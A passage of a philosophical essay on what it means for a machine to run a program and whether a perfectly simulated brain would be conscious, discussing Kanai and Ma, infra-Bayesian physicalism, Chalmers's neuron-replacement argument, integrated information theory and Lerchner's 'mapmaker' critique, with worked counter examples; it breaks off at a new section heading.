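The series may be empty, so equivalent states must also have the same current output. We discard any states that the host can't reach from its starting state and merge equivalent states. Kanai and Ma call the result the canonical functional structure.

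A merged state still has a definite next state, because equivalent states lead to equivalent states after a "step". If they didn't, some series of inputs would distinguish the resulting states, and "step" followed by that series would distinguish the original two, so those wouldn't have been equivalent.

We can try this on the eight-state counter with a display that shows the remainder after division by 4. States 0 and 4 both show 0, and their displays will still match after any inputs, so they merge. The same is true of 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7. States from different pairs show different numbers, so nothing else merges. A step moves the host to the next pair, or from the fourth pair back to the first, and a hold changes nothing. The canonical structure is therefore the four-state counter.

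Kanai and Ma prove that any two hosts with the same outputs on every series of inputs have the same canonical structure, apart from the names of the states. This is because we can build the structure from the outputs alone, with one state for each distinct pattern of future outputs. For example, if the counter starts at 0, "step" and "step, hold" lead to the same state because the counter's later outputs will be the same whatever inputs follow. Computer scientists have long used this construction to find the smallest machine that does a given job. Kanai and Ma add the proposal that if consciousness depends on function, it depends only on this structure.

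This improves on the state map in two ways. First, there were twenty different ways to map the eight-state counter to a four-state one, but here the display leaves only one structure. Second, the program that only logs its inputs no longer qualifies automatically. To have the counter's structure, it would need a display that showed the right number after every input, and some part of the host would have to compute that number.

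### Choosing the display

The result depends heavily on what the display shows.

| Display of the eight-state counter | States that merge | Canonical structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remainder after division by 4 | 0 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7 | Four-state counter |
| Half the state, rounded down | None | Eight-state counter |
| Odd or even | All the odd states, all the even states | Two-state counter |
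| Nothing | All eight | One-state stone |

With the halving display, states 0 and 1 both show 0. But one step later they become 1 and 2, which show 0 and 1, so they aren't equivalent. To find the half-speed counter, we would have to change the timing as well as the display.

Kanai and Ma call the choice of inputs, outputs, interventions and timing the "interface". They accept that different interfaces give different structures, and leave it to a theory of consciousness to specify the right one. An emulator also needs a carefully chosen interface. A MacBook emulating an Elektronika can do far more than the Elektronika can, so it has the Elektronika's structure only if we ignore every key the Elektronika lacks and everything on the screen outside the emulator's window.

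The outputs also have to be physical events, such as light from a display. If any feature of the host could be an output, we could choose "having a log that would take the counter to 3", and the log would again meet the definition with nothing doing the calculation. Putnam's rock could meet it again in much the same way.

### Tables and sorting methods

A host that matches the target at the interface can differ from it in any way elsewhere. For example, insertion sort and merge sort have the same canonical structure if the display shows only the finished list and we ignore running time. Matching outputs was a poor test because it was loose in the same way.

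Lookup tables can qualify for the same reason. Kanai and Ma point out that a table with one response for each current input will usually fail, because it has no memory of earlier inputs. But if the table has an entry for every possible history of inputs, and each new input leads to the entry for the longer history, its outputs match the counter's on every series of inputs. Its infinitely many entries therefore merge into four states. Kanai and Ma argue that a functionalist who denies that such a table could be conscious must name some further property it lacks, though they don't claim that it could be conscious.

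Strictly speaking, no finite table passes. The table with 2,046 entries runs out after ten inputs, so an eleventh would distinguish it from the counter. However, Kanai and Ma expect practical uses of their definition to consider only a limited number of future inputs, which would let finite tables pass.

### Looking inside the host

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, which followed in June 2026, Kanai and Ma conclude that a system's external behavior isn't enough to determine whether two states are equivalent. They add interventions, such as holding an internal component at a fixed value, and readouts, or measurements of one or more components. Two states are now equivalent only if every admissible readout would give the same results for both over time, after every admissible intervention and every series of inputs.

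They illustrate this with a device that has two bits, x and y, and a one-bit input. At each step, x takes y's old value, while y takes x's old value, reversed if the input is 1. The display shows only x. There are at least three ways to build the device:

- a loop, with one component for x and one for y, which the device overwrites at every step
- an unfolded row, with a new pair of components for each step
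- a table that stores the output for every input history.

All three show the same outputs until the row ends. Suppose both bits start at 0 and every input is 0, so the display always shows 0. If somebody holds y at 1, the loop shows 1 from the next step on. To get the same effect from the row for ten steps, they would have to hold ten components, and the table has no y to hold. The three devices therefore have different structures under the enriched definition.

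It seems right to exclude the table, but the row is a harder case, because the similar row of adders plausibly runs the counter. An Elektronika emulated in a MacBook's virtual memory has no fixed components either. We could count the MacBook's list of where everything is as part of the mechanism, but then a row with a marker for the current pair of components should presumably pass too.

### Simulation and realization

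The June paper also distinguishes four relations that people tend to confuse when they call something "only a simulation". The examples in the table apply its definitions to the counter.

| Relation | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External simulation | An observer interprets one system's states as representing another's | A film of the counter |
| Implementation | Some map preserves the transitions, for all relevant inputs and changes | A log of inputs, under a map that runs the counter |
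| Intrinsic realization | The mapped states are also distinctions that affect what the system does | A counter made of brass gears |
| Duplication | The physical makeup matches as well | A second counter built from identical parts |

Intrinsic realization is the closest of these definitions to instantiation. The log does not meet this definition because what the logging program does next does not depend on which counter state the log would produce.

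One machine can stand in several of these relations to a brain. It might represent the brain for its programmers and also realize the brain's organization, so calling it a simulation doesn't settle whether it has a mind. Kanai and Ma's main result is that if consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic organization, and a machine realizes the same intrinsic organization as a conscious brain, then the machine is conscious. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The difficult questions are whether consciousness does depend on such organization, and what two systems must have in common to share it.

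*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that causal organization belongs to the system and not to an observer, but argues that any organization that different materials can share is still an abstraction. On its view, consciousness needs a metabolism that keeps the system in existence. Someone could accept this objection to functionalism and still agree with Kanai and Ma about which programs a machine runs.

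### Which interventions count?

Whether the eight-state counter matches a four-state counter depends on which readouts and changes are "admissible". If we may read and change only the last two of its three binary digits, which give the remainder after division by four, states 0 and 4 merge and the host is a four-state counter. If we may also read the first digit, nothing merges and the host no longer matches the four-state counter, even though it does everything the smaller counter does. A MacBook has many components with no counterpart in an Elektronika, so a long enough list of admissible readouts would exclude every emulator.

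*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* requires admissible interventions and readouts to belong to the system's own physical organization, but the first digit is as physical as the other two. The paper also allows states to be grouped, as long as the current group and the input determine the next group. The four pairs meet this condition, but so do the odd and even groups and the eight individual states. Kanai and Ma acknowledge they have no rule for choosing between levels of detail. Integrated information theory has such a rule, since it counts only the level at which a system is most integrated, but they don't want to assume that only one level can count.

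In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) accept that an observer's labels are arbitrary. They borrow an example from Alexander Lerchner, a critic of computational theories, in which the same voltage trace can stand for a Beethoven symphony or a series of stock prices. They treat the choice of the system's boundary, variables and interventions as a matter for scientific theory, and they don't claim that the system itself determines it. Once we have made that choice, though, they think the system's own dynamics can determine the right level of detail.

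One measure, effective information, is roughly how much we learn about the next state by setting the current one. For a step of the eight-state counter, it is 3 bits if we use all eight states, because each leads to a different next state, and 2 bits if we group them into four pairs. If we accept only the description with the most effective information, the host instantiates an eight-state counter but not the four-state counter inside it. The same rule could exclude programs running in an emulator.

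A critic could reply that choosing interventions is just another way of choosing labels. Ma and Kanai answer that a choice of interventions, unlike a label, can be wrong, because the effects it leads us to expect may not occur. This is a good answer to the charge that the choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that only one choice is right. Somebody who studies the last two digits of the counter and somebody who studies all three will both predict every step correctly, so no experiment on the counter could show that one of them had picked the wrong variables. The causal-graph definition in *Monk Treehouse* had a similar difficulty over which changes to test.

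### Which programs is the universe running?

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel started from the whole universe instead of a particular host. They wanted a theory of ideal agents that are part of the world they reason about. The standard theory separates the agent from its environment, so it needs extra rules to specify which parts of the physical world produce the agent's observations. Kosoy and Appel locate the agent by asking which inputs the universe runs the agent's program on.

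To answer this, they use what they call the bridge transform. It takes a hypothesis about how mathematics and physics fit together and gives the facts about computations that the physical world makes manifest. Leaving out probabilities, we can apply it in four steps.

1. List every combination of answers that the programs might give, as far as the agent knows. Each combination is a computational world.
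2. For each computational world, list the physical states that the hypothesis allows alongside it.
3. Take one physical state and collect all the computational worlds that the hypothesis allows alongside that state.
4. If a fact about a program's answer is true in all the worlds collected, the physical state makes it manifest.

Suppose a program starts the four-state counter at 2, gives it the inputs "step", "hold", "step", and then outputs the final state. The answer is 0, but the agent hasn't worked this out, so there are four computational worlds. The hypothesis describes three objects.

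| Object | Its physical state | Answers it leaves open | Manifest fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop that displays the answer | Shows 0 | 0 | The answer is 0 |
| Lamp that lights if the answer is even | Lit | 0, 2 | The answer is even |
| Stone | Unchanged | 0, 1, 2, 3 | None |

The laptop runs the program, the stone doesn't, and the lamp is somewhere in between. We get this result without choosing a state map. Renaming all the physical states wouldn't change it either, because the third step uses only which computational worlds go with which state. If we care about the counter's intermediate states, we can treat each one as the answer to a separate program.

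The method works only because the agent doesn't know the answer. If 2 + 2 equals 4 in every world on the agent's list, then even the stone rules out every other answer, and so makes the answer manifest. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy accepts this, saying that the universe is, roughly speaking, always running 2 + 2. She adds that the agent's ignorance must be Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the possible answers. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

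Two agents who know different amounts of mathematics could therefore disagree about whether a stone is running the counter. They would agree if they shared initial assumptions. Kosoy suggests starting from a prior that favours simple hypotheses, but describes finding the ultimate prior for general intelligence as a big open problem.

The transform also gives a set of facts, not a number of runs. A second laptop displaying the same answer would add nothing to the set, so the theory fails the counting test.

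### Why more computation is never worse

The full bridge transform is less definite than the four steps suggest. It allows the collection of worlds from the third step and any smaller collection that includes the true world. For the stone, it allows the collection 0, 1, 2, 3 but also 0 by itself, which would mean that the stone makes the answer manifest. So the transform can show that a program is running but can never rule out that it is.

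Infra-Bayesian agents deal with open possibilities by preparing for the worst. An agent that wants the counter to run plans as if the stone does nothing, and sensibly looks for a laptop. But an agent that doesn't want the counter to run plans as if it is already running whatever anyone does, so it would see no point in switching off the laptop.

Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle excludes agents with such preferences, because it requires that an agent's losses never go up when more facts about computations become manifest. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle implies that adding either experience never makes things worse for the agent, even if the red room is a torture chamber.

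On this theory, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and creating a separate world full of misery can't make things worse. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death. One reader asked how the theory could describe people, who can imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know", and then offered several possibilities. Another reader suggested that evolution made us avoid intense suffering so strongly that, as a side effect, we sometimes prefer not to exist. This may explain the preference, but the theory still can't represent it.

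In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange, though the theory was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

Someone who wants only a definition of running a program may avoid the problem. In the version without probabilities, the third step always gives a largest collection of worlds, which we can use without considering anyone's preferences. It is less clear what should replace this collection when a hypothesis mixes probabilities with Knightian uncertainty.

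### Working out goals from cells

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) tries to find agents' goals in a world that consists only of cells, such as Conway's Game of Life. Preference utilitarians think we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, but a grid of cells doesn't specify which agents exist or what they want.

Oesterheld takes any pattern in a finite group of cells at a particular time and imagines that somebody chose it in order to achieve a goal. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each goal:

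P(goal | pattern) = P(pattern | goal) × P(goal) / P(pattern).

P(pattern | goal) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with this goal would pick this pattern. P(goal) is the prior probability of the goal, before we look at the pattern. Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours goals with short descriptions in some programming language.

For example, suppose three cells can form eight patterns and there are only three possible goals. An indifferent chooser picks each pattern equally often. A chooser who wants to keep a neighbouring cell alive can use this pattern or one other. A chooser who wants exactly this pattern always picks it. Suppose also that describing these goals takes 1, 4 and 10 bits respectively, and each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability.

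| Goal | Chance of picking this pattern | Probability with equal priors | Probability with the simplicity prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | 1/8 | 7.7% | 66.0% |
| Keep a neighbour alive | 1/2 | 30.8% | 33.0% |
| Have exactly this pattern | 1 | 61.5% | 1.0% |

If every possible goal has the same prior probability, the best explanation of any object is that somebody wanted it to be exactly as it is. This goal fits perfectly because it is defined by how the object is, just as Putnam's labels fit the rock because they are chosen to match its states. The simplicity prior makes such a goal very improbable because its description has to include the object's whole pattern.

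But the prior depends on the programming language. A language with a one-symbol name for the tailor-made goal would give that goal a high prior. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long descriptions but can exceed the entire length of a short one. Oesterheld says the prior is ultimately subjective. He also notes that a full account of what a rational chooser would do must wait until philosophers agree on a theory of rational choice, and that nobody could compute the final result even in a simulated world.

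Oesterheld adds up the preferences of every pattern at every time, weighted by their probabilities, without first deciding which patterns are agents. He expects meaningless patterns to be indifferent. This suits a utilitarian, who needs to know how much weight to give each preference.

Two very different programs can serve the same goal equally well, so a definition based on goals doesn't define what it means to run a program. We could adapt it by replacing goals with programs, and ask how likely someone who wanted a four-state counter would be to choose a particular object. They would be very unlikely to choose a rock, but they might be just as happy with a lookup table as with a real counter, so it would be hard to distinguish those two using the adapted definition.

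### What somebody still has to supply

Each proposal does without an observer's state map, but each needs something else from outside, and gives absurd results at both extremes.

| Proposal | What it takes as given | At one extreme | At the other extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical Functionalism | An interface | With no outputs, every host matches a stone | With every physical detail as an output, brass and electronic counters differ |
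| The enriched definition | A list of interventions and readouts | With only ordinary inputs and outputs, tables pass | With every component included, emulators fail |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | A hypothesis linking mathematics and physics | If the agent knows every answer, every program is running | If any answer can go with any physical state, no program is running |
| Oesterheld's formalization | A prior over goals | With equal priors, every object wants to be as it is | With nearly all the weight on indifference, nothing wants anything |

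The definition needs a list of allowed interfaces that includes some and leaves out others, and nobody has found a principled way to write one. If a host runs a program whenever at least one interface reveals it, then the eight-state counter also runs the four-state and two-state counters, and so does the rock if any feature of an object can serve as an output. Requiring the match to hold for every interface would exclude the emulator.

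The choice of list makes a difference for emulators, which would include a simulated brain, but not in some other cases. A stone with only one state can't have the four-state counter's structure under any interface, and a physically identical copy has the same structure as the original under every interface.

A fact can depend on a choice and still be objective. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it against the track or against another train, but once we have said which, there is a correct answer. Likewise, the eight-state counter is objectively a four-state counter relative to a display of remainders. An engineer already knows which display matters, so a definition only needs to provide facts relative to that display.

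But it is hard to believe that somebody has a toothache relative to one interface and not another. A functionalist could say that a system has a mind for every level of detail at which it runs a suitable program, which may mean many more minds than we expected. Or they could propose a law of nature that selects one level, as integrated information theory does. Such a law might be true, but it would be a claim about consciousness that doesn't follow from the definition of running a program.

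## Is a perfectly simulated mind a mind?

Suppose somebody scans a woman's brain, and a laptop then simulates it perfectly, neuron by neuron. Whether the simulated woman has a mind depends on two separate premises.

1. Having a mind consists in running the right program.
2. There is a fact, independent of any observer, about which programs a machine is running.

Computational functionalists accept the first premise and usually need the second. Someone who rejects the first can agree that the laptop runs the woman's program and still deny that it feels anything. Someone who rejects the second can say that the laptop runs her program only under some people's descriptions, but whether something has a toothache doesn't seem to depend on how people describe it. Searle attacked the first premise with his Chinese room thought experiment and the second with his example of the wall. Kanai and Ma's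 result, that a machine with the same intrinsic organization as a conscious brain is conscious, assumes versions of both.

### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

Chalmers defended the first premise in 1995 with an argument about gradual replacement. A surgeon replaces one of the woman's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would. Her other neurons receive the same signals as before, so her behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until her whole brain consists of chips.

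Suppose she is looking at a ripe tomato. She sees bright red at the start and, if chips can't support experience, nothing at the end. Her experience could disappear all at once when the surgeon replaces one particular neuron, but it is hard to believe that a single cell among billions could matter so much. Or it could fade, so that halfway through she sees a dull pink. She would still say the tomato was bright red, and Chalmers argues that she would believe it too. She would be attentive and reasoning normally, yet wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is logically possible but very implausible, and concludes that her experience stays the same throughout.

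In a second version, the surgeon leaves part of her brain in place and installs a chip circuit beside it, with a switch to choose which one is active. If the neurons made her see the tomato as red and the chips made her see it as blue, its colour would change for her whenever somebody flipped the switch. But she would never remark on it, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain.

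Chalmers relies on the idea that a rational person would notice if most of her experience had gone. Unlike the argument that turned merge sort into insertion sort, his doesn't assume that small changes can never add up to a large one. Someone could reject his idea by pointing out, for example, that some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind. But their thinking is usually impaired in other ways, while the woman's isn't, so I think the argument gives real support to the first premise without proving it.

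However, the woman with chips in her head differs from a program on a laptop. Each chip has its own place and connections, while the laptop may have a single processor that works out what each neuron does, one neuron at a time. Chalmers addresses this difference with a longer series of cases, in which tiny demons do the neurons' work instead of chips. Neighbouring demons merge their jobs until one demon is left, updating a slip of paper for each neuron. He argues that the experience should survive this too, for the same reasons.

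Throughout the series, something corresponds to each neuron and changes when that neuron would have changed. So the argument supports the claim that a step-by-step simulation of the neurons would be conscious, but not the claim that a lookup table producing the same conversation would be.

### Storms and Tetris

The last stage of this series closely resembles the Chinese room. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. A functionalist can reply that the man is only part of the system, like the demon or the laptop's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese by itself.

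Searle also distinguishes simulating a thing from duplicating it. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire burns nothing down, so he sees no reason to expect a simulated mind to have experiences. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine. J. Mark Bishop and S. J. Nasuto emphasize in *From Maps to Metabolism* that he believes an artificial machine could think too if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

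But some things are real even when they are simulated. When the MacBook emulates an Elektronika that is running Tetris, the person at the keyboard really plays Tetris. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 2 really adds them. A storm needs water, whereas anything that follows the rules of Tetris is a game of Tetris. The comparison with storms therefore can't settle whether a simulated mind is a mind until we know whether minds are more like storms or like Tetris. Functionalists think that remembering, planning and being in pain are like Tetris, while Searle thinks they are like storms.

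### Two ways to wire a counter

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) offers a reason to side with Searle. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Christof Koch compare experience to mass. A computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time as the star would. They argue that experience likewise requires a system that really has certain causal powers. The computer is as real as the brain, but we have to examine the causal powers of its own parts, not those of the brain it simulates.

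IIT's supporters start from features they think every experience has, and look for physical counterparts. One feature is unity. Someone who sees the word "HONEYMOON" has one experience of the whole word, rather than separate experiences of "HONEY" and "MOON". So the physical basis of the experience should be a whole that we can't split into independent parts. In outline, the calculation has four steps.

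1. Describe the system as a set of units, usually with two states each, and find how every joint state leads to the next.
2. Measure how much the system's present state determines about its own previous and next states.
3. Consider the ways of cutting the system into parts, and find the cut that makes the least difference. The amount lost at that cut is φs. If some cut makes no difference, φs is 0.
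4. Compare all possible sets of units. The set with the highest φs is a complex, and only a complex has experiences. Set it aside and repeat the search among the remaining units.

The amount of experience in a complex is Φ, a total that covers the causes and effects its parts specify and how these overlap.

An example shows how this differs from a test of behaviour. We can build the counter that moves by itself from two switches in at least two ways. In the "carry" wiring, the right switch changes at every step, and the left switch changes if the right one was on. In the "loop" wiring, the left switch takes the right one's old position, and the right switch takes the opposite of the left one's old position.

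| Counter | Carry wiring | Loop wiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 0 | 00 | 00 |

Each wiring cycles through four states, so a one-to-one map connects their states. But in the carry wiring, the left switch never affects the right one, so cutting that link changes nothing and φs is 0 for the pair. In the loop wiring, each switch depends on the other, and any cut makes a difference.

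*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) contains a similar example with three machines, each made of three units, that count to eight, as a tollbooth might count coins before opening its gate. All three give the same outputs and go through the same pattern of states. In one, influence between the units runs only one way, from the first to the other two. That machine has a φs of 0 as a whole and breaks up into two small complexes.

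Such machines have physically different wiring, so I don't think the natural objection that they differ only in which pattern of switches represents each number, and that this choice is arbitrary, is decisive. The example also doesn't force functionalists to disagree with IIT. Chalmers's account of implementation also includes a program's components and how they affect one another, so he could say that the two wirings run different programs.

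### Four units and a computer

The disagreement is clearer when one system simulates the other's components as well as its states. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply IIT to a small target system and a basic stored-program computer that simulates it, both mathematical models made of simple on-off units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) describe the design and results in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*.

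The target has four units, P, Q, R and S. Each is either on or off, so the target has 16 possible states, and its rule specifies which state follows each one. The computer has 117 units and works through a cycle for each step of the target.

1. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the target's current state.
2. The program and instruction registers hold the target's rule.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among signals, combines the state with the rule to get the next state.
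4. Buffer units hold the next state until the clock lets the data registers change.

Each cycle takes eight updates, during which the data registers stay the same. After that they show the target's next state. A very simple state map that reads the four data registers after every eighth update therefore works. This is an ordinary emulator, so any definition of instantiation that includes emulators should include it.

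| | Target | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole system | Above 0 | 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | At most 6 in each complex |

The target forms a single complex, while the computer divides into 24 small ones. IIT identifies an experience with the causal structure of a complex, so if the theory is right, the two systems differ in experience even though they do the same thing. The target would have one experience, presumably a very slight one. The computer as a whole would have none, though each of its 24 complexes would have a tiny one.

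The result holds whatever state the systems are in. Treating groups of units as larger components doesn't change it either, because the grouping still fails to reproduce the target's causal structure. Marshall and colleagues attribute this partly to bottlenecks, where the influence of many parts has to pass through a few.

They then had the computer simulate a different four-unit target, which follows one of Wolfram's rules for rows of black and white cells. The new target's causal structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's hardly changed. According to Marshall and colleagues, a larger computer with the same design could simulate any target and would still break up into small complexes. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experiences.

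This conclusion applies to one kind of hardware, not to artificial machines in general. Marshall and colleagues think that neuromorphic computers, whose parts work in parallel and are connected more like a brain's, might form large complexes, and they plan to analyze these computers in the same way. So the simulated woman might be conscious on one computer and not on another, even though she would say the same things on both.

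### How far to trust the theory

The calculations show that the target and the computer have different causal structures. To conclude that they also differ in experience, we have to accept IIT.

The theory has some support from neuroscience. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it have trouble with movement and speech but report no loss of consciousness. IIT can explain this, because the cerebellum consists largely of separate modules with little feedback between them. IIT also led researchers to a clinical measure, the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. Marshall and colleagues report that the index reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep, anaesthesia and patients with brain damage.

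But a functionalist can explain these findings too. The cerebellum does a different job from the rest of the brain, and a sleeping brain does different things from a waking one, so in each case the unconscious system may be running the wrong program. If the unfolding argument is right, no behavioural test could decide between IIT and functionalism either.

IIT also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Aaronson objects in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that, according to IIT, a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than a human being if it were large enough. In his reply, Tononi accepted a similar consequence, that a plain grid of logic gates can be conscious.

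In the case of Olympia, the machine whose idle spares seemed to determine whether it had a toothache, supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) reject Maudlin's claim that experience depends only on the activity going on at the time. Marshall and colleagues say that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could fire, but not if it can't.

Supporters of IIT also have to reject part of Chalmers's reasoning. If the chips in the woman's head affect one another just as her neurons did, IIT gives no reason to think that her experience has changed. But at some point as the demons merge into one, the system loses its integration, and she loses her experience without noticing. Supporters of IIT accept this openly, because they think two systems can do the same things but differ in what they experience. I think this is a serious problem for IIT, though functionalists have to accept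 something almost as odd, that a demon and a great many slips of paper could feel pain.

### The mapmaker

Findlay and colleagues assume that the computer simulates the target, so they don't challenge the second premise. Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) challenges it directly. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he states that the findings don't reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). His argument is roughly as follows.

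1. Physical processes are continuous. For example, the voltage in a wire can take any value between 4 and 7.
2. A computation works with a finite set of distinct symbols, such as 0 and 1.
3. Physics doesn't divide continuous processes into symbols. Somebody has to do this, and Lerchner refers to that person as the mapmaker.
4. So computation is a description that depends on a mapmaker, and not a process that happens in the machine by itself.
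5. The mapmaker must already have experiences, because the symbols get their meaning from concepts that the mapmaker has formed through experience.
6. Computation therefore can't produce experience, because there has to be experience before there can be any computation.

Lerchner uses "instantiate" for the relation between a conscious system and consciousness, not for a relation between programs. In his terms, a machine that simulates a mind imitates its behaviour, and the machine's voltages cause everything it does, regardless of what they represent. To instantiate a mind, in his view, a system would need the right physical constitution.

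The third step seems to me the weakest. Suppose the wire leads to a logic gate that outputs 7 volts whether its input is 6.8 volts or 7. Circuits are designed this way so that small errors don't build up. The line between high and low voltages therefore depends on how the gate responds, and it would respond the same way if everybody forgot what it was for. People have to decide whether 7 volts means 1 or 0, but a functionalist who cares only about the pattern of states doesn't need that decision.

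Lerchner could correctly answer that the gate also supports other divisions, since we might divide its states more finely or sort them by temperature. Ma and Kanai had the same difficulty with levels of detail. But the fact that several divisions fit the physics does not show that a division exists only when somebody makes it.

Lerchner's fourth step moves from how we describe a machine to what the machine does. A person needs the concept of roundness to describe a coin as round, but the coin rolls whether or not anybody describes it. The step works only if computation differs from roundness in this way, and a functionalist will say that this is the point in dispute.

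In a published reply, Alex Bogdan objects to the fifth step. He argues that Lerchner treats having genuine concepts as already requiring conscious experience, which comes close to deciding the question by definition. Someone who thinks concepts are abilities, such as the ability to sort red things from green ones, would deny that a mapmaker has to be conscious. A machine could then presumably be a mapmaker.

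*The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026), a more sympathetic reply, accepts Lerchner's argument in full and adds three conditions that it says he left vague.

Even if Lerchner's argument succeeds, it shows only that the program doesn't make the laptop conscious. It leaves open whether something else does. Lerchner says that if an artificial system were ever conscious, this would be because of its physical constitution, and a laptop has one too. To rule out that this constitution makes the laptop conscious, he would have to say which physical properties matter. He thinks we can assess whether AI systems are conscious without a finished theory of consciousness, but ruling out consciousness on physical grounds seems to require a good part of one.

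### What a missing definition shows

Lerchner might find some encouragement in the failure of every definition so far. If nobody can define what it is for a machine to run a program without referring to an observer, perhaps running a program is only a matter of how an observer describes the machine.

People often agree on what a concept applies to long before they can define it. Mathematicians could recognize mechanical methods of calculation for centuries before Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined them in 1936. In 1930, the lack of a definition would have been a bad reason to think that whether a method was mechanical depended on who was judging it.

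The comparison with computability is only partly reassuring for functionalists. Church's and Turing's definitions looked very different but covered exactly the same functions, which is one of the main reasons people accept them. Definitions of instantiation, however, disagree about emulators, lookup tables and unfolded networks, and even those that avoid an observer's state map depend on some other choice. This pattern is some evidence that instantiation itself depends on a choice, and it is better evidence than the mere absence of a definition.

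Still, it falls well short of proof. Putnam's argument shows that a rock runs every program under one loose definition, not under every definition. A choice could also matter in only some cases, as the choice of interface matters for emulators but not for exact physical copies. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but this doesn't make it a matter of opinion whether a horse is alive. However, a brain simulated on a laptop is an emulated program, so the choice of interface matters in the case functionalists care about.

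### Cameras, eyes and living cells

Some people think a program could get its meaning from the world instead of from a mapmaker if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle replied to an early version of this proposal that a camera would only give the man in the room more symbols. Lerchner has a similar answer, which Bishop and Nasuto set out in three stages. First, sensors turn light, heat and pressure into voltages, which a converter turns into numbers. Then the program works on the numbers. Finally, motors turn the results into movement. Lerchner argues that the program deals with numbers and never with the world, so adding a body doesn't help.

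This argument seems to apply to people too. Cells at the back of the eye turn light into electrical signals, and no light reaches the rest of the brain. If converting light into signals cuts a robot's program off from the world, we need to know why it doesn't do the same to a person. Lerchner could reply that brain signals are physical processes and not symbols, but the robot's voltages are physical processes too.

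Another objection is that he is simply prejudiced in favour of living things. He denies this and says that a non-biological system could in principle meet the physical conditions for experience.

Bishop and Nasuto agree with much of Lerchner's argument but think others made its main points first. They trace the distinction between a description and the thing described to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that a map is not the territory. They also compare Lerchner with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who says we can describe a system at many levels, each of which leaves something out. Floridi uses this as advice about method, whereas Lerchner draws a conclusion about what computers are.

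They also reply on his behalf to mechanists such as Piccinini, arguing that a computation that a brain and a machine can share is an abstract type, so somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Coins and wheels are both round, and they can roll because of their shape, whether or not anyone has classified them as round.

Bishop and Nasuto themselves hold that experience requires metabolism, because they think only a system that maintains itself has anything at stake. They cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent commands back, but the robot showed no sign of understanding or of acting on its own account. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the rest of the organism. The experiment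 only weakly supports this view, because a small culture of neurons also lacks almost all of a brain's structure, so a functionalist would expect the same result.

### If somebody found a definition

If someone found a definition of instantiation that handled all the clear cases and didn't depend on an observer, Lerchner would have to give up the claim that computation is only a mapmaker's description, and his argument would fail at the fourth step. He could still reject functionalism, but he would need another reason to think the right program isn't enough. Bishop and Nasuto would lose their reply to the mechanists, though they could maintain that experience requires metabolism.

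Supporters of IIT could accept the definition without changing any of their calculations. The definition would be harder to reconcile with *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which uses the same 117-unit computer to argue that a computer as a whole is only an aggregate of "dust". On that view, the computer exists as a single thing only for its users, so it can't cause anything. But if the computer objectively runs a certain program, at least one fact about the whole computer doesn't depend on its users. The paper would then need to explain how a thing that exists only for its users can have such a property.

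Functionalists would gain the most from such a definition, since they would no longer have to worry that a rock has a mind or that a laptop's mind depends on its owner. But they would also have to accept what the definition implied about particular machines. If it counted the woman with chips in her head as running the program, but not the single demon with its slips of paper, they would have to agree that merging the demons had changed the program. The simulated woman on the laptop might then have no mind, however much she sounded like the original. If the definition did count the laptop as running the program, they would still need arguments such as Chalmers's to support the first premise.

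## How many simulated minds are there, and when does a model of a person contain one?

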